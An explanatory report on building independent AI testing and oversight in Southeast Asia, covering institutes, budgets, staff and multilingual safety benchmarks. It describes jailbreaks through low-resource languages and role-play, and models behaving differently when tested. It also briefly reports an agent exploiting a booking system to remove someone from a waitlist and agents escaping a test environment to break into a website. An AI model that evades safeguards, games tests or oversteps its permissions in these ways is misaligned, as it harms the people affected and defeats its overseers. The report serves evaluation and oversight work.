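# Whether middle-income countries can build independent capacity to test and oversee AI systems: the case of Southeast Asia

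## What independent testing and oversight of AI consist of

Independent testing of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people who do not answer to an AI system's maker examine how the system behaves and report their findings. Oversight adds an authority with the power to act on those findings, for example by ordering a hospital to switch off a faulty chatbot. It is still unclear whether the middle-income countries of Southeast Asia can build either capacity themselves. This matters in practice because the region mostly uses AI models built by companies elsewhere.

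Advanced model development and large-scale computing are still concentrated in a small number of countries, according to Stanford University's yearly survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026). American companies produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese companies produced 30 (The Next Web, 2026). But products built on these models are used everywhere. The second *International AI Safety Report* points out that when one model powers many applications, a fault in it can spread to all of them (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A clinic in Manila and a bank in Hanoi may therefore have the same defect because their products use the same model.

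A developer usually knows far more about its model's defects than its customers do. It knows what data went into the model, what went wrong during development and how the model did on internal tests, and it keeps much of this to itself. Even a frank developer may not have run the tests that would reveal a defect. Roupakia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *AI risks and governance in Southeast Asia* that the region has over 1,000 spoken languages, many of them under-represented in training data. Bengio and colleagues report that users can sometimes get past a model's safeguards by writing in a language uncommon in its training data. Good test results in English are therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in Khmer or Javanese.

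### Which countries are middle-income

Every July the World Bank sorts economies into four groups by gross national income per person in the previous year. In the July 2026 revision, which holds until the end of June 2027, Vietnam and the Philippines rose from the lower-middle to the upper-middle group and no country moved down, according to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why* (2026). The other Southeast Asian countries stayed in the same groups as the year before. The table combines the two lists with the current income limits from Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026).

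| Group | Income per person, 2025 | Southeast Asian countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower-middle | $1,176 to $4,635 | Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar, Timor-Leste |
| Upper-middle | $4,636 to $14,375 | Indonesia, Malaysia, Philippines, Thailand, Vietnam |
| High | above $14,375 | Brunei, Singapore |

Nine of the eleven countries in Southeast Asia are middle-income. Singapore is not, so its institutes' achievements are little guide to what Laos could afford. Vietnam, at $4,970 per person, and the Philippines, at $4,850, only just passed the upper-middle-income threshold. The Straits Times' *Vietnam, Philippines raised to World Bank’s upper-middle-income status* (2026) reports that moving up may reduce a government's access to cheap development loans.

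"Middle-income" covers a wide range of countries, with income per person at the top about twelve times that at the bottom. Income per person is also a poor guide to whether a state can pay for a testing laboratory, because a laboratory's cost depends little on population size. Indonesia can spread that cost over some 280 million people, while Timor-Leste has fewer than two million.

### The model, the system and the effect on people

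A model is the trained core of an AI product. It is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as a reply. A system is what somebody builds around the model, including standing instructions, a database to consult, filters on the replies and the app on the user's phone. The effect on people is what happens when someone reads the reply and acts on it.

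Testing an AI model and testing the system built on it show different things. For a chatbot that gives medical advice, testing the model can show whether it has the relevant medical knowledge and how readily it gives dangerous answers. Testing the system can show whether the chatbot, with its own instructions and leaflets, passes that knowledge on. An outdated leaflet in the database may lead to a wrong answer where the model alone would have answered correctly, or a filter may catch the model's error. Only observing patients can show whether they understood the advice, or whether they saw a doctor sooner or later than they otherwise would have.

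Models that do well on tests often do less well in use. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warm or empathetic. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. They also cite a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong test scores still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. A regulator who saw only the test scores would have missed both problems.

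### Evaluations, audits and who carries them out

An evaluation is an empirical test of what an AI model or system can do, how it behaves or what harm it may cause. The most common form is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules that makes models easy to compare. In red-teaming, people or automated programs act as attackers and adapt their attempts to the system they are testing. This can reveal failures that a benchmark would miss, though results vary with who is on the team and how many attempts they get. Field-testing examines a system in the setting where it is used.

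An audit is a structured, documented examination of one particular system that is in use or about to enter use. It may include evaluations, but it also looks at records, procedures and the people who run the system. (Bengio and colleagues use the word more widely, for formal reviews of models and of a company's compliance with standards as well.)

Evaluations and audits also differ in who does the work. In first-party work, a developer tests its own model, or a hospital its own chatbot. In second-party work, the developer, the user or a funder of either hires someone else, such as a consultancy, and normally sets the scope. In third-party work, the tester is an outsider with no such tie, such as a university group or a state institute. Third-party work is not necessarily better, because a developer's own staff can often inspect a model's internal workings and test it before release, while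 most outsiders see only the finished product. However, third-party testers are not paid by anyone with a stake in the product.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a consortium of research organisations that carry out third-party evaluations, proposed minimum requirements for such work in its 2025 standard, AEF-1. According to the summary in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), an evaluator should be able to ask the model open-ended questions and ideally see its internals. The evaluator should also have enough computing power to explore and refine its tests, enough time to be thorough, and control over scope, methods and the presentation of results.

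### From a test to a decision

Suppose a hospital group in Java puts a chatbot on its website. The model is American, a local contractor has added instructions and health leaflets, and people describe their symptoms to it in Indonesian. An outside team wants to know whether its advice is safe.

The team first has to choose a specific harm, since "unsafe advice" is too vague to test. It might choose dengue, a mosquito-borne fever in which aspirin and ibuprofen raise the risk of bleeding. It would then test whether the chatbot recommends one of these drugs to someone with likely dengue, or fails to send a patient with warning signs to hospital. To choose the harm, the team needs clinicians who know the local diseases, and it needs the freedom to put dengue first. A team that borrowed its list of harms from a country without dengue might overlook the disease.

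The next step is to write the test cases, say 300 messages phrased as patients would type them, with abbreviations, regional words and folk terms. Many Indonesians, for example, call a range of flu-like complaints *masuk angin* ("wind has entered"), a phrase that a test translated from English would not contain. For each message, doctors list what an acceptable reply must include and must leave out. This work requires native speakers, medical staff and money to pay them. The messages should also look real, because Bengio and colleagues report that models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently when tested.

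To test the chatbot itself, the team then needs the hospital's permission or a public website whose terms allow testing. To test the underlying model, it needs an account with the American developer. Either route may give only black-box access, which lets the team send messages and read replies. A team that can reach only the model cannot assess the contractor's instructions or the leaflets.

A model can reply differently to the same message, so the team might send each message five times and collect 1,500 replies, recording the date, the settings and the version of the model. The team needs an engineer, software to send and store the messages, and either a budget for the developer's usage fees or, if anyone can download the model, its own computers to run it on.

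Careless scoring can undo the team's earlier work. Two doctors could mark each reply against the written criteria, with a third to settle disagreements. A second AI model could mark the replies faster, but someone would have to check its marks on Indonesian replies against the doctors' marks, because a model that marks well in English may not do so in Indonesian. If the chatbot handles all 300 cases correctly, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at a 95% confidence level. (The rule of thumb is three divided by the number of cases.) With 10,000 such conversations a month, that would allow up to 100 dangerous replies. This upper limit holds only if the 300 messages resemble a random sample of what patients ask.

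To publish its findings, the team needs contracts that give neither the hospital nor the developer a veto, and some protection against legal threats. The team can reasonably show them both the findings early so that they can fix a dangerous fault before it becomes public. It may also keep part of the test set private, because a developer that trains on published questions can raise the chatbot's score without making it safer.

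Finally, an authority has to act on the results. A health ministry, for instance, might require the hospital to block advice on drugs, add a route to a human nurse or suspend the service. To do this, it needs staff who can read the study critically and legal power over the hospital. It also has to decide how many failures are too many, which no test can determine. Somebody has to repeat the test when the developer updates the model, because the old result may no longer hold.

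### What makes an evaluator independent

Adan and colleagues set three necessary conditions for independent evaluation, so an evaluation by an outsider does not automatically qualify. First, evaluators must be able to choose their methods, interpret the results and publish without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies their resources. Second, they must have the practical ability to run and repeat tests. Third, their institution must last long enough to keep assessing systems over time. The paper applies this framework to African projects and international joint tests.

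Meeting one condition does not make up for failing another. The Indonesian team could publish a harshly critical report on dengue advice without anyone's approval, then find that it has no money to test the next version. A well-equipped laboratory could run the test every week under a contract that lets the developer approve each publication. The first condition can also fail without any explicit pressure, because a team that hopes for more free credits from a developer next year has a reason to soften its findings.

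To explain how such dependence arises, Adan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of authority. One is design authority, the power to decide what evaluators test, what counts as harm and how they score the results. In its fuller form, this means controlling the testing framework, and in its thinner form, contributing content to a framework that someone else controls. For example, doctors in Jakarta who write 300 dengue questions for a foreign laboratory's safety test have only the thinner form. If the laboratory's scoring rules treat any reply ending in "please see a doctor" as safe, the doctors cannot change that rule.

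Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that a test needs. Adan and colleagues count it as the evaluator's own when the evaluator controls the resources for the funded period and the provider cannot withdraw them at will. A charitable grant meets this standard, but free credits from a provider only partly meet it. This distinction is debatable because grants also run out, and a team without money is no better placed to repeat a test than a team without credits. That is a good reason to keep continuity as a separate condition.

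An evaluator can hold either kind of authority without the other. Researchers in Masakhane, an African language-technology community, designed a benchmark called Uhura but ran it through companies' commercial services, with free credits from OpenAI. They had design authority, while the companies controlled access to the models. A Southeast Asian university would be in the reverse position if it downloaded an open model to its own machines and ran a foreign benchmark unchanged. Nobody could cut off its access to the model, but the benchmark might not cover local concerns such as dengue.

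Adan and colleagues acknowledge that it is somewhat circular to say independence requires infrastructure, since the definition of independence includes the ability to run tests. The standard is also demanding, and they think few academic evaluations anywhere would document all of AEF-1's minimum conditions. It makes more sense to ask how independent an evaluator is, and which of the three conditions it falls short on, than to sort evaluators into independent and dependent.

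### Testing is not yet oversight

Oversight requires both evidence and the power to act on it, though the same body need not hold both. A university can satisfy all three conditions and still change nothing, because it cannot order a hospital to do anything. A ministry may have wide legal powers but no evidence to guide their use except what the supplier provides. A laboratory that does not issue orders may find it easier to win cooperation from companies, but then someone in the ministry must be obliged to read its findings.

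Roupakia and colleagues described Southeast Asian AI policies in force by March 2025 as unevenly implemented and largely voluntary, with few enforceable safeguards. They recommended independent oversight bodies with enforcement powers. Timing limits what such bodies could do. According to Bengio and colleagues, no established mechanism exists for checking, before release, a developer's own decision that the remaining risk is acceptable. By the time an Indonesian team can test the chatbot, the American company has normally already released the model. The Indonesian authorities can then decide only whether this hospital may go on using the chatbot, and under what restrictions.

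## Public institutions and testing staff in Southeast Asia

A health ministry that wants its own evidence about a hospital chatbot needs a state laboratory, a university team or a private firm to produce it. Malaysia founded a state institute for this work in 2026 and was still setting it up at the end of the year. Thailand has a centre that trains people and writes guidance. Singapore, which is much richer than either, has a state institute that tests models and several private firms that test for paying clients.

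### Malaysia's new institute

Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, launched AI Malaysia on 28 July 2026, according to MyDIGITAL's *Official launch of AI Malaysia* (2026). GovInsider's *Malaysia sets up permanent corporation and safety institute* describes it as a permanent corporation under the Ministry of Digital that builds on the work of the National AI Office, which dates from December 2024. The launch also introduced the Malaysia AI Safety Institute (MY-AISafe), which is part of the corporation.

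MY-AISafe's job is to give regulators and other organisations the technical expertise to evaluate AI risks. In late November the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, told parliament that it would research, test and assess safety risks and develop evaluation methods and safety standards. He also said that the government was still developing the institute, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026). Neither GovInsider's report nor the corporation's web page, AI Malaysia's *About NAIO*, gives the institute's budget, staff numbers, equipment or any test results. Four months is a short time to hire people and finish a study, so the lack of results is not yet a sign of failure.

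The institute's place inside AI Malaysia could cause more lasting trouble. The corporation exists to speed up the adoption of AI, and its six functions include carrying out the national AI action plan as well as running MY-AISafe. If the institute found that a tutoring chatbot bound for a thousand government schools often gave wrong explanations in Malay, publishing the finding would delay a project that AI Malaysia is meant to speed up. Staff who softened the finding for that reason would no longer meet Adan and colleagues' requirement that they be free from undue influence. The government is also handing out the kind of product that the institute may need to test. At the July launch, Anwar announced three months' free access to premium AI tools for young people who complete a government AI course, with a target of 100,000 users.

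The arrangement still has advantages. An institute inside the lead agency can learn early which systems ministries plan to buy, and it can hire engineers without first setting up its own payroll department. The government could limit the conflict of interest, for instance by giving the institute its own budget line, a director whom AI Malaysia cannot dismiss over a finding, and a duty to publish results within a fixed time.

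Malaysia's planned AI bill may help MY-AISafe decide what to test, because it would create a system for reporting AI incidents. The government expects to table the bill in early 2027, according to The Star's *Gobind* (2026). Gobind has named children's emotional dependence on AI companions as one risk that concerns the government. If people reported that a companion app pleads with children not to log off, MY-AISafe could write test conversations based on those reports and count how often the app does it. Without testers, the ministry could count the complaints but would have to ask the supplier how common the behaviour was.

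### What Malaysia spends

Malaysia's Ministry of Finance allotted RM9 million (about US$2.1 million) to the National AI Office for 2026 in the federal spending estimates, *Anggaran Perbelanjaan Persekutuan 2026*. The allotment is 0.7% of the Ministry of Digital's RM1.36 billion budget, most of which goes to digital government services. The estimates predate MY-AISafe and list no funding for it by name.

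| Body or activity | 2026 allocation | Posts listed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National AI Office (now AI Malaysia) | RM9.0 million | None; paid as a grant |
| CyberSecurity Malaysia | RM16.0 million to run, RM11.35 million for development | None; operating money paid as a grant |
| Personal data protection | RM5.95 million | 48 |

The National AI Office may still have had staff despite the missing posts, since a grant-funded body can hire people outside the ministry's official headcount. Its true budget is also uncertain. TechNode Global reports that Anwar gave the office almost RM20 million in his budget speech, partly to train skilled workers. The Ministry of Digital's estimates have only one entry under the office's name, so the rest may be listed under another heading. In August 2026 Gobind said that AI Malaysia needed significant funding for experts and infrastructure and that he would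 focus on this in the 2027 budget, but he named no sum, according to Bernama's *Digital Ministry Studying Incentives To Promote AI Use In 2027 Budget* (2026).

Malaysia budgets RM3.78 million in pay for 48 data-protection posts, or about RM79,000 (US$19,000) per post. Twelve AI testers paid three times that amount would cost RM2.8 million a year, less than a third of the smaller figure for the National AI Office. Malaysia can therefore afford a small team at these higher salaries, though computing and model access fees would be extra.

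RM9 million would not pay for an institute like Britain's. In 2023 the British government announced £100 million (about US$125 million at the time), more than fifty times as much, to start the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. In 2022 Singapore put S$50 million (about US$36 million) into the Digital Trust Centre, a university research centre that it later made its AI Safety Institute. Both were start-up sums rather than yearly budgets, and both paid for research as well as testing, so the comparison is rough. The British institute also has a different task, because it looks for dangerous abilities in frontier models, sometimes before their release. That takes far more people and computing power than checking whether a hospital's chatbot gives safe advice in Malay.

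### Standards and certificates

Malaysia also has an online platform, MY-AI Standards, which opened on 10 March 2026 and brings together more than 80 international AI standards, according to Human Resources Online's *Malaysia launches MY-AI standards to guide responsible AI adoption* (2026). CyberSecurity Malaysia, the national cybersecurity agency, developed it with the National AI Office. Gobind called the platform "trust infrastructure", according to The Star's *MY-AI standards to anchor trusted AI development, address deepfake risks, says Gobind* (2026). He said the government still had to identify the agencies that would implement and enforce the standards, and he hoped to see institutions built for the purpose by 2030, according to Newswav's *Malaysia aims for clear AI standards progress within a year*.

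A library of standards can save a new testing team months of work because the team doesn't have to invent its own vocabulary or procedures, but someone still has to apply the standards to a particular product.

One of the platform's supporters, the state-owned standards company SIRIM, offers a certificate in AI management. It also holds the national record for the most auditors in one organisation, with 396, according to a sponsored article in The Star, *SIRIM introduces new AI and Innovation Management certifications* (2025). That figure includes auditors of every kind and doesn't show how many could test a language model. A management auditor who visited the hospital would check, for example, that a named person is responsible for the chatbot, that staff log complaints and that someone reviews the supplier's updates. The hospital could pass all of these checks even if its chatbot still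 recommended ibuprofen to patients with dengue.

Still, auditors know how to gather evidence, interview reluctant staff and write findings that hold up when challenged. Many engineers have never had to do any of this. Seconding two or three SIRIM auditors to MY-AISafe might quickly make its reports usable by a regulator.

### Thailand's centre for guidance and training

Thailand's Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA), a public body under the digital economy ministry, has run an AI Governance Center since 2022. At the end of June 2026 it turned the centre into the AI Governance Practice Center. The new centre offers tools, training, advice and model frameworks, and helps organisations with everything from initial risk analysis to monitoring after launch, according to Pattaya Mail's *Thailand expands AI governance efforts with week-long national forum* (2026). The organisation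 that uses the AI does the monitoring, and the centre advises it.

Most of the published numbers concern training. GovInsider's *Thailand readies mandatory AI rules for public agencies* reports that ETDA started with 40 trainers and wants to reach 3,000 executives by 2027. Neither this article nor Pattaya Mail's mentions a budget, a number of permanent staff or a test of any AI system. The centre's expert fellows do research, develop courses and give advice. Those ETDA lists include legal scholars from Chulalongkorn and Thammasat universities and an AI strategist from a business school. This is a sensible group for writing rules and courses, but a testing team would need more engineers.

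After a student recently used generative AI to manipulate a classmate's picture and shared it, ETDA trained 100 secondary-school teachers in AI ethics and produced a playbook for schools. A testing body could have tried the same kind of manipulation, using photos of consenting adults, on the ten image tools most popular with Thai teenagers and published which tools refused. Teachers would then have known which apps to worry about, and the ministry could have raised specific results with the companies.

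Training may still prevent more harm per baht than a laboratory would. Thousands of Thai offices are buying AI systems, and no laboratory could test them all. An executive trained to ask suppliers how their products perform in Thai, and to refuse vague answers, can stop a bad purchase before anyone is hurt. But the executive has no way to check the suppliers' answers. This inability to check will matter more if ETDA succeeds in making its AI guidelines binding on state agencies, because someone will then have to judge whether the agencies' systems comply.

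A June 2025 press release, IPST (2025), described the centre as a future regional hub with certification programmes and a research arm, although this may mean certifying people who pass a course rather than AI products. ETDA also wants to make it a UNESCO Category 2 centre, a status for institutes that work with the UN's education and science agency but rely on their host country for money. That process will probably run until early 2028. The status could bring prestige and foreign partners, but Thailand would still have to fund any laboratory.

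### The other middle-income countries

Vietnam, Indonesia and the Philippines together have about 500 million people, far more than Malaysia and Thailand. The Ministry of Science and Technology is mainly responsible for AI in Vietnam, as is the Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs in Indonesia, while several departments share responsibility in the Philippines. All three countries have public research bodies that could develop a testing unit. Indonesia's national research agency, BRIN, employs AI and cybersecurity researchers. The Philippine trade department launched a Center for AI Research in 2024, and the science department's Advanced Science and Technology Institute has run high-performance computers for researchers.

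These institutions have engineers who speak the country's languages, an advantage over a laboratory in London. But governments set them up mainly to develop AI or help industry use it, so a testing unit inside one would face the same conflict as MY-AISafe. Its researchers might also see testing other people's products as bad for their careers, since universities and research agencies tend to reward new methods more than careful checks.

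Cambodia, Laos and Timor-Leste are much smaller, and a full laboratory would be hard to justify there. They could more realistically start with two or three people in the digital ministry who can rerun a test designed by a larger neighbour, add cases in Khmer, Lao or Tetum, and report how the results differ. In Myanmar the main obstacle is political, because a state laboratory that answered to a military-backed government could hardly act as an independent check on that government's use of AI, for example in surveillance.

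### Singapore's institute and private testers

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates media and telecoms, introduced a testing framework and free software called AI Verify in 2022. An IMDA subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, now sets AI standards with companies. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tests models for safety risks and has taken part in joint tests with institutes abroad.

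In October 2026 IMDA launched a starter kit for testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports that testers check both whether the agent reached the right outcome and how it got there. They go through the logs to see which tools the agent used, what information it opened, what it decided at each step and whether it stayed within its permissions. The article also describes an Australian case in which an agent asked to book a gym class found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. A tester who looked only for a confirmed booking could have passed that agent.

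The kit is a guide that organisations can use on their own systems. For those that want outside help, the foundation accredits testing firms. In October it approved the first five: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Applicants must show that they can test competently, have a track record, can deliver what they promise and are financially sound.

The full database of AIDX, one such firm, holds about 10,000 test cases, sorted by risks such as threatening content, cultural bias and privacy. 정 (2026), in the Korean article *AI도 출시 전 '안전검사'* ("AI, too, gets a 'safety check' before release"), reports that the firm scores each result from 1 to 5, with low marks for producing dangerous content and high marks for refusing properly. The client receives a report card that shows where the system is weak. This breakdown is important because an average can hide a serious fault.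 If a chatbot scored 5 on 9,800 cases and 1 on the other 200, its average would be 4.92, and a manager who saw only the average might not ask what went wrong in those 200.

The programme calls these firms third-party testers, but their work is second-party evaluation because the client hires them. The accreditation criteria that Chee lists cover competence and long-term viability, but not the freedom to publish against a client's wishes. A firm that published embarrassing results would soon lose clients. A regulator could avoid this problem by choosing the tester itself and paying from a levy on all the companies it supervises, so that no single company could reward a tester for a favourable result.

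Large suppliers also have a say in how Singapore tests AI systems. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among more than 20 companies that IMDA consulted on the kit. In June 2026 Singapore and Microsoft signed an agreement to collaborate on testing frontier models and to exchange good practice (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*). These contacts give Singapore technical knowledge that a small country would struggle to get otherwise. They also give companies a chance to steer testing towards faults they already know how to fix, which is a good reason to design some of the tests without them.

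Malaysia or Thailand could borrow much from Singapore. The agent kit could serve as a checklist, and a Malaysian bank could already hire one of the accredited firms. Singapore has also proposed an international standard for benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which went before a meeting of more than 35 national standards bodies in April, according to EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*. If it passes, a laboratory in Manila could follow the same written procedure as one in Berlin. Singapore's neighbours would find it harder to copy its market for private testing, because testing firms need paying clients and a district hospital in Laos could not afford them.

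### The people a testing team needs

Software engineers build the program that runs the test. This is ordinary work for a good programmer, and AI coding tools have made it quicker. It is harder to notice when a bad result comes from the program rather than the chatbot. For example, if the program cuts off long replies, the chatbot may appear to leave out warnings that it actually gave.

Statisticians decide how many cases a test needs and how much to trust the result. Suppose a hospital's chatbot fails on 5% of messages and the supplier says an update has cut this to 3%. A team that tested each version on 300 messages would expect 15 failures before the update and 9 after, a difference that could easily be luck. It would need about 1,500 messages per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of that size at the usual 5% significance level, though fewer may do if both versions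 receive the same messages. A statistician would also be wary of high agreement between markers. If two doctors each mark 95% of replies as safe, they will agree on about 90% of them even if they mark at random, so 92% agreement is only slightly better than chance.

Security specialists look for ways around a system's safeguards and keep the test itself under control. Chee recalls that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. If a company with OpenAI's resources can lose control of a test, a new institute with one security engineer should probably start with chatbots that can only reply in text, and wait to test agents until it has a sealed environment.

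An institute does not have to permanently employ the nurses, loan officers or teachers who know the subject and the language. It could keep a core of perhaps six engineers, statisticians and security specialists and pay a dozen nurses for three weeks when it tests a medical chatbot. The core team would still need someone who can turn a nurse's concern about a reply into a scoring rule that another nurse would apply in the same way.

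It is hard to say how many people in Southeast Asia can do the technical jobs, partly because "AI evaluator" is barely a profession yet. The figures that governments and companies publish are a poor substitute for a count of testers. Neither SIRIM's 396 auditors nor the 3,000 executives ETDA hopes to train are testers, although a few of them might become testers with another year of technical training. A count of people who have already designed, run and published an evaluation of an AI system would be more useful.

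Pay will make testers hard to keep. The average of RM79,000 in Malaysia's data-protection budget includes junior and clerical posts, so it understates what a senior specialist in government earns. But the leading American AI companies pay experienced engineers several hundred thousand US dollars a year, and no ministry in the region can match that. Singapore is a nearer competitor. Hundreds of thousands of Malaysians already work there, and its accredited testing firms need the same skills. Testers can move easily because knowing how to find the weak points of an American model is as useful in Singapore as in Kuala Lumpur.

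An institute that cannot compete on salary can let researchers publish under their own names, which they value, and offer joint university posts so that they can keep teaching. A government could also pay for a master's degree in return for several years of service, as Malaysia has long done with scholarships in other fields. Some people would leave anyway, but the institute can continue its work if it writes down its methods and keeps its test sets in order, so that a newcomer can repeat last year's test without help from the person who designed it.

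### Which bodies test

Titles are a poor guide to what these organisations do. The table sorts them by their main work at the end of 2026.

| Body | Main work | Does it test AI systems? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MY-AISafe, Malaysia | Testing, methods and standards | In its mandate, but the government is still developing it |
| MY-AI Standards, Malaysia | Collecting standards, learning and support | No |
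| SIRIM, Malaysia | Certifying how organisations manage AI | No; it audits management |
| AI Governance Practice Center, Thailand | Tools, training and advice | Not among its listed services |
| AI Safety Institute, Singapore | Testing and evaluating models | Yes |
| AI Verify Foundation, Singapore | Standards, test kits and accreditation | Mostly equips and approves others |
| Accredited firms, Singapore | Testing for clients | Yes, when a client hires them |

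To find out whether a public body tests AI systems or only writes guidance, an official can ask for its latest test report. The report should give the product and its version, the date, the number of test cases, the scoring rules and the failures. A body that can offer only a framework or a list of workshops belongs with those that write guidance. MY-AISafe could show that it does testing with a small study, such as sending 300 Malay messages to one public-service chatbot, if it published both the method and the failures.

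## Safety tests in Southeast Asian languages

Testing a model on 300 Malay messages would be worthwhile even if its developer had tested it thoroughly in English. AI models sometimes refuse a harmful request in English but comply with it in Khmer, Burmese or Javanese. This difference between languages has almost disappeared in several leading models, at least in the languages researchers have checked. It is still large in some small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

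### Why a refusal can fail in another language

Language models learn mainly from text on the web, where some languages are scarce. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) groups languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Vietnamese and Indonesian each account for more than 1% of it, Thai for between 0.1% and 1%, and Burmese, Javanese and Tamil for less than 0.1% each. Researchers call languages with little web text "low-resource", even when they have many speakers, as Javanese does with tens of millions.

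Developers train models to refuse harmful requests mostly with English examples, and rely on this training carrying over to other languages. When it doesn't, the model may still have recognized that the request was harmful. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) describes a pattern of activity inside models that marks a request as harmful. The researchers could detect this pattern in low-resource languages even when the model went on to answer, but it was weaker there. When they artificially strengthened it in a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, the model refused more often. The pattern therefore seems to be present in these languages but too weak to trigger a refusal.

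People in the region mix languages within a sentence or type Thai in Latin letters, and safety training probably includes little such text. Kasikornbank, a large Thai bank, built a chatbot to explain only insurance and perks to its staff, and had it tested in Thai, romanised Thai, English and a mixture of Thai and English. When testers asked in Thai about the stock exchange, the chatbot named specific shares in a way that could be taken as investment advice, according to GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026).

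Local references can matter as much as the language. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, a safety test in English and Korean (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused to plan a smuggling route from Mexico to the United States but planned one from China to Korea. Claude Opus 4.5, by contrast, explained in detail how to get an untraceable gun in Dallas but refused when the request named the Korean city of Incheon. The researchers picked these two cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often either pattern occurs.

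### How large the gap is now

In early tests, translating harmful requests into low-resource languages could get past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages, according to the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026). In 2024 Deng and colleagues found that models gave unsafe answers about three times as often in low-resource languages, according to *Minionese* (2026). Their test, MultiJail, consists of harmful English requests that native speakers translated into nine other languages, including Vietnamese, Thai and Javanese.

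Lee and colleagues reran MultiJail on 13 models, most of them released in 2025, and collected 81,900 answers. In Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, 24.5% of the answers were unsafe, compared with 22.2% in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. They report that the difference is not statistically significant, which is surprising because chance would rarely produce a 2.3-point gap in so many independent answers. It is safer to conclude that the average gap is small than that it has disappeared.

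The average also hides large differences between models. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were very slightly safer in the low-resource languages. The paper reports a gap of no more than one point for all the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but its own figure for Gemini 3 Pro is 2.8 points worse in the low-resource languages. Mistral Large 3 was 8.8 points worse, and Llama 3.1-8B was 17.4 points worse. Llama 3.1-8B is small enough to run on a single graphics card, so a clinic or start-up with little money might well choose a model like it.

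This result is encouraging for Javanese, but it provides little evidence about Burmese, Khmer or Lao, which MultiJail does not cover. MultiJail has also been public since 2023, so developers may have trained their models on its questions. Companies have since replaced many of the models in the rerun.

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested models in English and seven regional languages. On 600 general prompts per language, some harmful and some harmless, GPT-4.1 replied safely 98.9% of the time in English and 98.4% in the regional languages, while Llama 3.1-70B fell from 90.9% to 83.6%. On prompts about local culture, GPT-4.1 fell from 86.7% in English to 81.8% in the regional languages, and Llama 3.1-70B from 83.2% to 70.9%. One AI model judged the English replies to the cultural prompts and a different one judged the regional replies, so some of the gap on those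 prompts may come from the judges.

### Building a local test

Writing a safety test starts with a list of local harms. Before Singapore's first regional red-teaming challenge, in late 2024, IMDA held online workshops in which experts from nine Asian countries named the biases that worried them most. The Vietnamese experts chose gender, age and geography, and the Indonesians chose religion, social class and geography, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025). Test writers can also draw on existing records. For *ThaiSafetyBench* (2026), Ukarapol, Chukamphaeng and colleagues turned false stories collected by Thailand's Anti-Fake News Center into requests to spread them.

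Tasawong and colleagues asked native speakers to write a safe and a harmful prompt on the same subject, such as a festival or a famous landmark. The pairs show whether a model refuses any prompt containing a sensitive word. A model that refused every question about Buddhist monks would appear safe on the harmful prompts, but it couldn't help a Thai pupil with homework about them.

Translated tests are still useful because only the same request in two languages can isolate the effect of language. But translation can make a model look either safer or less safe than it is. Lee and colleagues tested 14 models and found less harmful content in Korean replies than in English ones, by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. Many of their prompts used tricks such as role-play to get past safeguards. When the researchers asked directly instead, the difference was small for closed models and reversed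 for open ones. Some of the tricks probably worked less well after translation, which made the models look safer in Korean than they were.

Next, several native speakers label each prompt or reply as safe or harmful without seeing one another's labels. Tasawong and colleagues hired 50 students at $18 an hour, after a trial on ten items. For part of the benchmark, they wanted four people to label each item and took the majority view, but they list only three Filipino speakers. They found no qualified annotators for Khmer or Lao, so the benchmark leaves both out. *SEA-Guard* (2026), a safety filter made for the region, also leaves them out. A government that wants tests in Khmer may have to train and pay annotators before it hires engineers.

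Annotators may disagree because they are careless, or because their society is divided. Some Thai annotators considered criticism of the royal family safe and others considered it unsafe, so Tasawong and colleagues added a third label, "sensitive", for items without a clear majority. They used "unsafe" both for requests for help with violence and for a request to mock a Bangkok museum as creepy. A regulator who saw only the total could not tell whether it reflected danger or rudeness, so a test should report each kind of harm separately.

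The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two doctors in the earlier example agree on 92% of replies, but chance would give 90.5%, so their kappa is only about 0.16. They need clearer instructions before anyone relies on their labels.

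### How an unreliable judge distorts a result

Reading 81,900 answers by hand is impractical, so most large tests use an AI model to judge responses. Ukarapol and colleagues averaged the judgments from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025), a study of Singapore's low-resource languages, used only GPT-4o mini.

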